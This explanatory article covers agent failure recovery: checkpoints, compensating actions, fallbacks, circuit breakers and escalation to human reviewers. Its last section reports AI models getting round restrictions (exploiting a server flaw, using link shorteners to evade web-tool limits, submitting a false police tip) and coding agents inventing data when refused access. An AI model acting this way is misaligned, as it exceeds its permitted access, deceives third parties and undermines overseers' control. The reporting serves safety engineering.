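| Continue without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Restoring only the conversation was worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the conversation then described files that had since changed. Forgetting the failed attempt was also harmful, likely because the agent was more likely to repeat it.

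In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of images without changing six deliberately damaged test files. It repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that continued after the overwrite could not recreate the damaged files. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered them but lost the repairs, and failed in all 26 restarts. AgentRewind returned to the point just before the cataloguing, which restored the damaged files and kept the repairs, and then completed the task.

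The benchmark suits this method because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. After each failed submission, the test environment also showed the agent the first requirement it had missed, and few real tasks provide such feedback. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, AgentRewind raised the success rate by less, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

Restoring a saved copy can also destroy other people's work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports tests in which an agent edited a file and a colleague then made a separate change. Restoring the old file erased the colleague's change every time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the colleague's work if the two had changed different paragraphs. If they had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for someone to sort out. Builders should therefore test whether an undo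 both removes the mistake and preserves later work.

### Compensating actions

AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to external services. Another method, the *saga*, reverses such changes with new actions. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed it for databases in 1987. As Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, explain, a saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a *compensating action* that can undo its effects. If steps T₁ to Tₖ succeed and the next one fails, the system carries out the compensating actions C in reverse order:

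T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

The order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the shop discovers the misread policy after the refund agent has sent its email, working backwards gives the following list.

| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 11. Email the customer | Send a correction | She has read the first email and may have spent the money |
| 10. Add a note to her account | Mark the note as withdrawn | A harmless record |
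| 9. Mark the order as refunded | Restore the old status | Nothing, unless another system has already used the new status |
| 8. Pay $80 | Ask her to return the money | She may refuse |
| 1–7. Look things up and calculate | None needed outside the conversation | Nothing |

The shop can't unsend the email. It can send a correction, but it can't unsend that either, and undoing the steps in strict reverse order would send the correction before the shop knows whether it will get the money back. If the shop then decides to let her keep the refund, the correction will be wrong as well. The shop should settle the payment first and write to her once. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a cancellation message after a mistaken notification as a form of compensation. It also argues that software should clearly mark actions it can't undo instead of offering a misleading "undo" button.

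RAC, the system by Perera and colleagues, automates this process. It logs every tool call, and when one fails, it retries the call, then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it works back through the log and calls a compensating tool for each completed action, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Developers can specify these pairs, or a language model can guess them. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC left no bookings behind in two of three runs. *SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system based on sagas, succeeded in one, and an ordinary agent in none, even with instructions on how to recover. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs per system are too few to rank them, and Perera and colleagues had to modify SagaLLM's code to make it work.

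A more serious weakness is that RAC treats an action as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating tool. It would treat the refund agent's email as harmless because no tool can unsend it. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because raising an error for every tool without an inverse would interrupt many harmless actions, such as printing text.

Compensation also requires knowing which changes took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) interrupted four kinds of multi-part operation halfway through. Among runs in which the agent could do the task without a fault, simple retries, idempotency keys and a local log of changes recovered none. Checking the external state before retrying recovered 26%, all in a cloud deployment where the agent could see which part had finished. In the other three operations, a leftover lock file, a hidden partial upload and a half-created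 database table prevented recovery. The study did not test checkpoints or compensating actions across the benchmark, partly because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service and partly because the agents had no predefined inverse actions.

### How many actions have an undo

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for a true undo. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must have permission to restore it, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. They used these conditions to sort 536 agent tools into five classes.

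| Class | Tools | Example for a shop |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | Look up an order |
| Restorable | 31 | Edit a private draft after saving the old version |
| Compensable at a known cost | 18 | Book a courier who charges a fixed cancellation fee |
| Hard to recover | 39 | Suspend a customer's account |
| Irreversible | 115 | Email a customer |

By this count, 57% of the 203 tools that change something are irreversible. The labels are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. When one of them reviewed 148 labels, again with AI help, he agreed with 75 and moved 67 to a class that is harder to undo, so the drafts may understate how hard the tools' effects are to undo. The 57% is a share of the available tools and doesn't account for how often agents use each one.

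A tool may have several effects, and the hardest one to undo should determine its class. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that calculates this class automatically and won't start if a developer has claimed that a tool is easier to undo than its effects are.

### Putting irreversible actions last

Some simple arithmetic shows why the order of steps matters. Suppose steps A and B don't depend on each other, fail with probabilities q_A and q_B, and cost u_A and u_B to undo. If A goes first, the system has to undo it when A succeeds and B then fails. The expected cost is

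(1 − q_A) · q_B · u_A

If B goes first, the expected cost is (1 − q_B) · q_A · u_B. When both steps are equally likely to fail, the one that costs more to undo should go last. Suppose the payment and the change to the order record each fail 2% of the time, and undoing the payment costs $80 while undoing the record change costs $1. The expected cost is $1.57 if the payment goes first and 2 cents if the record change goes first.

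The shop can reorder the refund run accordingly. After step 7, the agent marks the order as "refund pending", adds the note and drafts the email. The harness then checks the request against the returns policy, makes the payment and, once the payment service confirms it, sends the email. The check is essential because a misread policy doesn't make any of the earlier steps fail, so without the check, the new order would only delay the wrong payment.

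Cordon enforces a similar order for any run. It makes file changes in a separate copy and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon examines the run as a whole and either releases everything or cancels it. Chen and colleagues tested it on 45 workflows that each contained a harmful action, such as a routine cleanup command that would delete many files. An ordinary agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Checks based on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed these workflows around risks that appear only across several steps, so the result doesn't show how often Cordon would help in ordinary use. In a separate test, rollback took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent resumed correctly in all 15 checks.

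*CoAgent* (2026) applies the same idea to several agents working at once. Each tool has to save the information needed to undo its action before it acts, because a command that deletes a database also destroys the information needed to restore it. External emails and payments can't be undone, so the system blocks them until every agent earlier in the order has made its changes final.

While an action is held back, later steps can't use its result. The refund agent can't confirm the payment in its email while the payment is still in the outbox, so the shop has to release the payment first and the email second. If the email then fails, the payment has already gone out. Cordon can only record a released action for a later audit or compensation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and finds none that removes the need to reconcile such actions with the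 outside service.

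## Falling back to a simpler method

Retrying a step helps only if the original method can still work. If the model's provider is down, or the agent misreads the same policy on every attempt, the system needs another way to handle the request. This fallback usually does less than the original method, and it can also fail.

### What can replace a failed part

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends switching to another tool when a tool fails, another model when the usual one is unavailable, and a single agent when several agents fail to coordinate. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* suggests reading from copies of a database and queuing changes while the main database is down.

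A fixed rule can also replace a model's decision. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) describes agents that plan how to restore electricity. If a model returns no valid choice, ordinary code picks the plan with the highest score. The score rises with the load restored and the number of critical loads served, and falls with each breach of a voltage or line limit.

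The refund shop could arrange its fallbacks in a chain.

| Level | Method | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The usual agent | Nothing |
| 2 | The same agent with another provider's model | Prompts and monitor thresholds that suit the model |
| 3 | A fixed form that checks the delivery date and refunds one item | Unusual cases, such as faulty goods |
| 4 | Read-only mode, with answers from saved copies and a queue for refund requests | Immediate refunds and up-to-date order details |
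| 5 | A member of staff | Speed and staff time |

The system doesn't have to try every level. If the payment service is down, paying through the form will fail too, so the system should go straight to level 4.

A replacement route may reach the goal but leave out a safety check. In an example from *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), an agent has to scan a file before uploading it, but the scanner is unavailable. The agent could use another scanner or call an upload tool directly, skipping the scan. The refund shop's returns-limit check should therefore cover every route that leads to a payment. Switching to a second payment service after a timeout is also risky, because the second service has no record of the first one's idempotency key and may pay the customer again.

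Builders can write fallback routes in advance or let the model look for one. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a prepared route takes over in about 10 milliseconds, while a model needs 1 to 2.5 seconds to work out an alternative. That delay is acceptable for a task such as a refund, but prepared routes have another advantage, which is that builders can test them in advance. The paper warns that when several tools fail together, prepared routes may leave a task partly finished without anyone noticing.

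Agents can be good at finding substitutes when a failure is obvious. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through chains of arithmetic with injected faults. When the calculation tool failed, the agent did the arithmetic itself and recovered every time, but it never recovered when the fault was misleading material in its context or an action taken too early. Two other Claude models showed the same pattern. A fallback therefore needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the agent noticing the problem.

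### Circuit breakers

When a tool is failing, the fallback is usually triggered by a *circuit breaker*, a small program that counts failed calls. It has three states. When it is *closed*, calls go through normally. When it is *open*, the harness stops calling the tool and uses the fallback at once. When it is *half-open*, the harness lets a test call through to see whether the tool has recovered.

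AWS suggests, for example, opening the breaker when 50% of calls in a 60-second period fail or five calls in a row time out, then testing the tool again after 30 seconds. Suppose the shop's agents query the order database 20 times a minute, and each call times out after 10 seconds.

| Time | State | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Closed | One of the last 20 calls failed (5%) |
| 10:01:00 | Closed, then open | 11 of the last 20 calls failed (55%) |
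| 10:01:00–10:01:30 | Open | Agents read saved copies of the orders |
| 10:01:30 | Half-open | A test call goes out and times out 10 seconds later |
| 10:01:40–10:02:10 | Open | Agents go back to the saved copies |
| 10:02:10 | Half-open, then closed | A test call succeeds and normal service resumes |

The agents would have made about 23 calls in those 70 seconds. The breaker lets through only the two test calls, which saves up to three and a half minutes of waiting and reduces the load on a struggling database. AWS recommends storing the breaker's state where every agent can read it, so that they don't each have to discover the outage.

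If a tool gets only two calls a minute, one failure is a 50% failure rate, so the builder should also require a minimum number of calls before blocking the tool. Errors that the agent causes, such as a made-up order number, shouldn't count, because counting them would block a healthy database. For a payment service, the test call should be a harmless look-up rather than a refund.

A misread policy never opens this breaker, because every call succeeds. But the shop can count failed returns-limit checks in the same way, and switch to the form if the check blocks at least five of the last 20 payments. If the check normally blocks 2% of payments, independently of each other, about one group of 20 payments in 26,000 would trigger the switch by chance. If a model update made the agent misread the policy in 40% of cases, 95% of groups would trigger it.

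### A fixed order of recovery

A system with several responses to failure also needs a rule for choosing between them. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes a strict order of responses for agents that follow a written plan.

| Level | Typical cause | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Local retry | A timeout or network error | Nothing |
| Local patch | Output that breaks its specification, or an authorisation error | The settings of the failed step |
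| Replanning | A missing dependency or an invalid plan | The whole plan |

The system must exhaust each level before starting the next. Software enforces this order by recording whether each failed step is untouched, retried or patched. It rejects a patch until the step has been retried, and a new plan until every failed step has been patched. If the refund agent's policy search fails, for example, the system would repeat the search, then correct its arguments, and only then write a plan that finds the policy another way.

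The order is meant to stop an agent from retrying forever or abandoning a good plan after a brief network fault, but Wei offers little evidence that it does. The paper reports no experiments, and its review of 70 open-source projects was informal. Wei saw endless recovery loops in three of four projects that run agents as flexible graphs and in none of seven built as state machines, but this comparison doesn't test the order of recovery steps.

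A strict order also wastes effort when the cause of a failure is already clear. If the plan lacks a necessary step, retrying the failed step won't add it. Wei counts a level as exhausted when an error can't be patched, but the software still has to record a retry and a patch before it accepts a new plan.

A simple cost comparison shows when to skip a level. Suppose a cheap response costs c and works with probability s, and the next response costs C and always works. Trying the cheap one first has an expected cost of c + (1 − s)C, which is less than C only if

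c < s·C

If a retry takes 2 seconds and replanning takes 60, retrying is worthwhile when it works more than once in 30 attempts. If the agent has no permission to issue refunds, retrying a refund can't succeed (s is zero), so the system should skip it. The cost c also includes possible harm. If repeating an $80 payment without an idempotency key has a 10% chance of paying twice, that adds an expected $8 to c.

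Other designs choose the response case by case. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) bases the choice on the diagnosed type of failure, the state of the run and the remaining budget. In *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026), a physics agent's language model picks freely from seven responses, including a substitute tool. Both designs depend on a correct diagnosis, but the wording rules that Woo and colleagues tested gave no advice for two thirds of errors. A reasonable compromise is to use the fixed order by default and skip levels only for errors that the tool itself labels as permanent or unsafe to repeat.

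### Switching models in the middle of a run

When a model becomes unavailable halfway through a task, its replacement has to continue work it didn't start. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson et al., 2026) measured how well this works on 500 real software problems. The study paired a cheap model with a strong one from the same company (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol) and switched between them at seven preset points in the first half of a typical run. The new model always received the edited files, along with either the full history of the run, a summary, or no history.

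The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem. The single-model results differ between directions because each comparison includes only runs that lasted long enough for a switch.

| Method | Cheap to strong, Claude | Cheap to strong, GPT | Strong to cheap, Claude | Strong to cheap, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
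| Strong model only | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Switch with full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Switch with the first model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Switch without history | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| Discard everything and restart with the strong model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 | Not tested | Not tested |

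A strong model that took over with the full history closed less than half of the gap between the two models. With Claude, discarding the first model's work and restarting with the strong model cost less and succeeded more often. Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart row from separate runs, so its success rate equals the strong model's by construction. Removing the history helped strong models and hurt cheap ones, which suggests that a weak model's reasoning misleads the model that takes over, while a strong model's reasoning helps it.

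If a shop's main model goes down and a cheaper one takes over, the strong-to-cheap columns suggest passing on the history, or at least a summary. If a cheap agent gets stuck and a stronger model takes over, the shop should pass on less.

These results come from coding, where the agent knows the whole task at the start. In a separate test, Claude models received a task's requirements gradually over a conversation, and switching to the strong model with the full history closed 86% of the gap. Customer service is more like this test, since customers often add details as they go. The switch points were also preset rather than triggered by a failure, and each problem had only one run per method.

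Choosing when to switch can also help. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) adds up warning signs from a cheap agent, such as repeated actions and stalled progress, and combines the total with an estimate of whether the strong model can do the task. The strong model takes over when this combined score passes a threshold. The method solved 159 of 274 simulated household tasks, while switching at a fixed step solved 137 at a similar average cost. *AgentBaton* (2026) found three signs that a coding task is ready to be handed to a cheaper model: a working draft exists, tests have produced feedback, and the remaining work is narrow.

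### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a stricter form of fallback called the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. A complex controller normally runs the system while a simple, verified one stands by. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the design as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

Sha explains the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, without letting it add, change or delete items, and then check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final result is always correct even when the fast program fails.

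Often nobody can check whether a controller's command is correct. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe, and let f(x, a) be the state that follows action a in state x. The system allows the action only if

f(x, a) ∈ R

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. It has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

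Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs in time, and the simple part works correctly despite those faults. Timing is easier for agents than for aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air. A harness can hold a refund for an hour with little harm, so waiting is often a safe fallback.

The other two properties are harder to achieve. The refund form is simple enough to verify, but it reads the same order records as the agent, so it can use a delivery date that the agent has wrongly changed. Many agent tasks, such as negotiating with an angry customer, have no simple method. However, the fallback doesn't have to match the agent's abilities. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only has to maintain or restore safety.

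Agents also usually lack a reliable description of R. In the refund run, a wrong payment clearly leaves R, because the form can't get the money back. Defining in advance which email texts are safe is much harder. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt such methods to failures of reasoning. The approach is more practical in engineering, where verified calculations already exist. In *GURU* (2026), a rules engine decides when a validated solver or collision-avoidance algorithm should take over from learned agents.

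Simplex would suit agents well if builders could meet its conditions. Its safety argument depends on the check and the simple method, not on the model, so it would still hold when builders replace the model, which they do often. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for this benefit.

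### The case against fallback

Amazon's engineers almost never use fallback for critical failures. Jacob Gabrielson explains why in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, using an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had started showing shipping speeds next to products. Each web server cached recent answers because the supply-chain database couldn't handle all the requests. If a cache failed, its server queried the database directly.

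This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database, which locked up. That took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only not have seen the shipping speeds.

Gabrielson argues from this case that a fallback rarely runs, so its bugs can stay hidden for years. Engineers find it hard to test, because the real trigger may be many machines failing together. When the fallback does run, it puts sudden load on whatever it uses. It is also usually worse than the main method in some way, since otherwise the company would use it all the time. Gabrielson concludes that engineers usually gain more by making the main method reliable.

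The same could happen to the refund shop if its agents make 1,000 model calls a minute and its backup provider allows only 200. During an outage, the backup would reject at least 80% of the calls, and retries would add more calls. Even a fallback that works well can hide the original fault. If the form handles every refund for a week, nobody may notice that the agent is broken.

AWS's guidance for agents nevertheless recommends fallback chains for every capability. The advice differs partly because an agent often depends on outside models and tools that its builder can't make more reliable. DoorDash, the delivery company, also accepts fallbacks as a last resort, reasoning that worse service can be better than an outage.

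Both AWS documents recommend testing fallbacks. The agent guidance recommends quarterly drills with injected faults, while Gabrielson wants any essential fallback to run in production as often as possible. A service can run its main method and the fallback all the time and choose randomly between their answers, which makes the fallback an equal alternative.

For the refund shop, sending the form a small share of real traffic would provide much more evidence than a drill. If the shop gets 1,000 refund requests a day and sends 5% of them to the form, the form receives 50 a day. After six days without a failure, the shop can be 95% confident that the form fails on less than 1% of requests. The shop must count requests the form can't handle as failures, or the failure rate will look too low.

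AWS also advises builders to tell users when quality has dropped. The form could explain that the usual assistant is unavailable and that unusual requests will take until the next day. Alerting the engineers whenever a fallback starts would keep the fallback from hiding the fault.

### When both methods fail together

If the main method and the fallback each work 99% of the time and fail independently, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, so the pair should work 99.99% of the time. This also assumes that the system detects every failure of the main method.

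Let ε be the main method's failure rate, c the share of its failures that the system detects, and q the chance that the fallback fails when the main method has failed. The combined failure rate is then

ε · [1 − c(1 − q)]

| Chance that the fallback fails too, q | Success if the system detects every failure | Success if it detects 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 99.99% | 99.69% |
| 10% | 99.90% | 99.63% |
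| 50% | 99.50% | 99.35% |
| 100% | 99.00% | 99.00% |

Even a modest link between the two methods' failures removes most of the benefit of a fallback. At q = 10%, the methods fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

The measured links between language models are much stronger than that. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents based on the same model both failed in 36.3% of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in only 14.6%. Assuming the agents were equally reliable, q is about 95%. Some of this may come from one agent passing poor work to the other. In the main experiment, the weakest link was between agents from different vendors, but even there the odds that one agent failed were about 18 times as high when the other had failed.

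Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems and found 17 (5.2%) that none of them solved. Correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%, so a builder who tests models two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail.

One reason is that some problems are hard for every model. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), differences in difficulty alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if models erred independently. Models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models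 agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

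A second provider's model therefore protects well against an outage at the first provider but poorly against a misread policy. The form fails for different reasons, because its returns limit is a fixed number that no model has to interpret. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, similarly argues that reliability depends less on how different the components are than on having a simple, reliable core.

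The form and the agent can still fail together if they rely on the same data. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) warns that agents built on different models often share an evidence source. If the order database contains the wrong delivery date, both models and the form will approve the same wrong refund. To catch the error, the shop would have to check the date against a separate source, such as the courier's tracking record.

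## Handing a run over to a person

The last level of the refund shop's fallback chain is a member of staff. People can settle cases that neither the agent nor the form can, such as a customer's claim that the headphones arrived broken. But staff time is limited, and people make mistakes, especially when they have to approve one request after another and nearly all are fine. The shop therefore has to decide which cases reach a person and what that person sees.

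### Four forms of escalation

*Escalation* means passing a decision or a whole run to a person. It takes four forms.

| Form | What the person does | What the agent does meanwhile | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects one proposed action | Waits | Staff approve the $80 payment before step 8 |
| Question | Supplies a fact or makes a choice | Waits, or does other work | The agent asks whether a scratched case counts as a fault |
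| Transfer | Takes over the task and finishes it | Stops | Staff take over from the agent when a customer disputes the policy |
| Review afterwards | Examines a finished run | Nothing, because the run is over | Staff check some of yesterday's refunds |

Requiring a person's approval can stop the wrong refund if that person notices the mistake. Letting the agent ask a person questions probably wouldn't stop it, because an agent that has misread the policy has no reason to ask about it. Reviewing runs afterwards is too late to stop the first wrong payment, but it doesn't keep customers waiting, and it can reveal a mistake the agent makes every day.

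The shop also needs a rule for when nobody answers. An unanswered approval request should count as a refusal. If a question goes unanswered, the agent can take the option that is easiest to reverse, such as leaving the order marked "refund pending". If no one is free to take over a conversation, the system should tell the customer when to expect a reply.

### Pausing and resuming a run

A reviewer may take minutes or days to answer, so the harness shouldn't keep the run active in the meantime. It can pause the run and resume it later using the same checkpoints that protect against crashes.

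1. The harness saves the conversation, the agent's files and the proposed tool call, including its idempotency key.
2. It marks the run as waiting, puts the request in a queue with a deadline, and stops the process.
3. The reviewer approves, rejects or edits the call. The harness records the answer, the reviewer's name and the time.
4. The harness looks up the facts behind the decision again, such as whether the order already has a refund.
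5. If nothing relevant has changed, it sends the stored call. Otherwise, it asks again.
6. It adds the result to the model's input, and the loop continues.

An approval should cover one call with fixed arguments, so the harness sends the stored call instead of having the model rewrite it. A rejection should include a reason, because Dubey's agents recovered far more often when they were told which check had failed.

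Some checks should use the facts as they were when the customer made the request. If she asks for a refund on day 29 and the reviewer answers on day 32, the check on the return deadline has to use day 29. But the check for an earlier refund has to use the current record, since a colleague may have paid her in the meantime.

### What the person needs to see

Suppose the agent has mistakenly adopted the 60-day limit and the harness sends a member of staff the request "Refund $80 for headphones? The return is within the limit." Most people would approve it, because it repeats the agent's mistake and includes nothing to check it against. A more useful request might look like this.

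| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The customer wants a refund on headphones |
| Steps taken | The agent found the order, read the policy and calculated the amount. It has changed nothing outside the run. |
| Evidence | Delivered 45 days ago. Policy text: "Headphones: 30 days from delivery." Limit the agent used: 60 days. |
| Proposed action | Pay $80.00 to the original card |
| What can be undone | The shop can't recover the payment unless the customer returns it |
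| Choices | Approve, reject with a reason, or take over |

The evidence row lets the person see the mistake in seconds. It should come from the shop's records and tool results instead of the agent's summary, which may sound just as confident when the agent is wrong.

Anthropic took a stricter approach with the automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer, a language model, sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tool results. Otherwise the agent might persuade it that a dangerous action was safe. In tests on actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the reviewer did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the tool results. A person checking a refund still needs the policy text, but the shop can put the agent's explanation last and label it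 as the agent's view.

People also seem to examine a whole plan more closely than a single action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of this gap exists because people can dislike a plan for many reasons and most commands are harmless. Still, the shop would probably get better decisions from one request covering the payment, the order record and the email than from three separate ones.

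### When a handover is worth its cost

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program should refuse to classify an item. The program compares the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of refusing. For an agent, let p be the probability that its proposed action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a review. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is pL, so a handover pays when

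pL > c

This treats the review as a fixed cost that settles the matter. Later work on *learning to defer*, such as *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018), recognises that the person who receives the case may also get it wrong. If the reviewer makes the wrong decision with probability e, a handover costs c + eL on average. It then pays when

pL > c + eL, or p > c/L + e

With a $200 loss, a $6 review and a 2% reviewer error rate, the threshold is 3% + 2% = 5%. The next table changes only the loss.

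| Loss from a wrong action | Hand over if the error probability is above |
|---|---|
| $20 | 32% |
| $80 | 9.5% |
| $200 | 5% |
| $1,000 | 2.6% |

The threshold never falls below 2%, however large the loss, because a reviewer who is wrong 2% of the time can't improve on an agent that is wrong less often.

The formula assumes that reviewers are equally likely to err on good and bad actions. Someone who approves nearly everything makes almost all of their mistakes on the bad ones. Let m be the share of bad actions the reviewer approves, and w the share of good actions the reviewer rejects. After a review, the decision is wrong with probability pm + (1 − p)w. Putting this in place of e and solving for p gives

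p > (c/L + w) / (1 − m + w)

When m and w are both 2%, the threshold is again 5%. For a reviewer who never rejects a good action, the threshold is about 3% if they catch 98% of the bad ones and 6% if they catch only half. This version still assumes that rejecting a valid refund costs as much as paying an invalid one. A builder who knows the two costs can enter them separately.

In both formulas, p must be the probability that the particular run is wrong, not the agent's average failure rate. It must also be calibrated, so that if a monitor gives a large group of runs a 5% risk, about one in twenty of them turn out to be wrong. The shop can check this by reviewing a sample afterwards.

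### How many cases people can review

Suppose the shop's agents handle 10,000 runs a day and 5% of them exceed the threshold. At six minutes each, the 500 reviews take 50 hours, which is more than six people can do in eight-hour days without a break. At $6 each, the reviews cost $3,000 a day.

Reviewing flagged runs takes far more staff when the monitor raises many false alarms. If 5% of runs fail and the shop hands over every run that Dubey's statistical monitor flags, reviewers receive 270 of the 500 failed runs along with 1,615 sound ones. Reviewing all the flagged runs would take about 188 hours a day.

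If the shop has only 20 hours of staff time, it can review 200 cases and should choose those with the largest expected saving per review, (p − e)L − c. The expected saving is $8.40 for an $80 refund with a 20% chance of being wrong, and $24 for a $1,000 refund with a 5% chance of being wrong. The shop should therefore review the $1,000 refund first, even though it is more likely to be correct.

A team that can just keep up on average will still have long queues at times. Take a single reviewer who is busy for a share u of the day. If cases arrive at random and their review times vary widely, a standard result from queueing theory puts the average wait at

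review time × u / (1 − u)

If each review takes six minutes, customers wait 24 minutes on average when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and nearly two hours at 95%. If the agent and the form both failed for a day, 10,000 cases would need 1,000 hours of staff time. Staff therefore can't replace the other fallbacks, and the system needs to queue or turn away most requests until service returns.

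### Whether agents know when to ask

A handover is easier if the agent recognises when it needs one. Most of the evidence from ordinary use concerns Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, using Claude to classify them. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The table lists the most common reasons why Claude stopped and why people interrupted it.

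| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To obtain test results or other clues to a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They could finish without more help | 7% |
| To ask for login details or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
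| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude stops to ask questions more often on complex tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty but doesn't show that it asks when it is about to make a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features may prompt some of them. A direct test would compare how often Claude makes mistakes when it asks, when it doesn't, and when it gets an answer. Only about one in nine stops was for approval, so Claude mostly asked about the user's preferences or for information.

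Other agents hand over too readily, like the customer service agents in Naagarajan and Streif's tests that gave up and transferred the customer. Some hide problems instead, like the coding agents in Woo and colleagues' experiment that invented data when a service refused them access.

Agents may also try to get around whatever blocks them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classed most of this behaviour as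 "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given.

An automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip, posing as someone who might have information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

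The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than two months later, and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. It is also changing how it trains its models.

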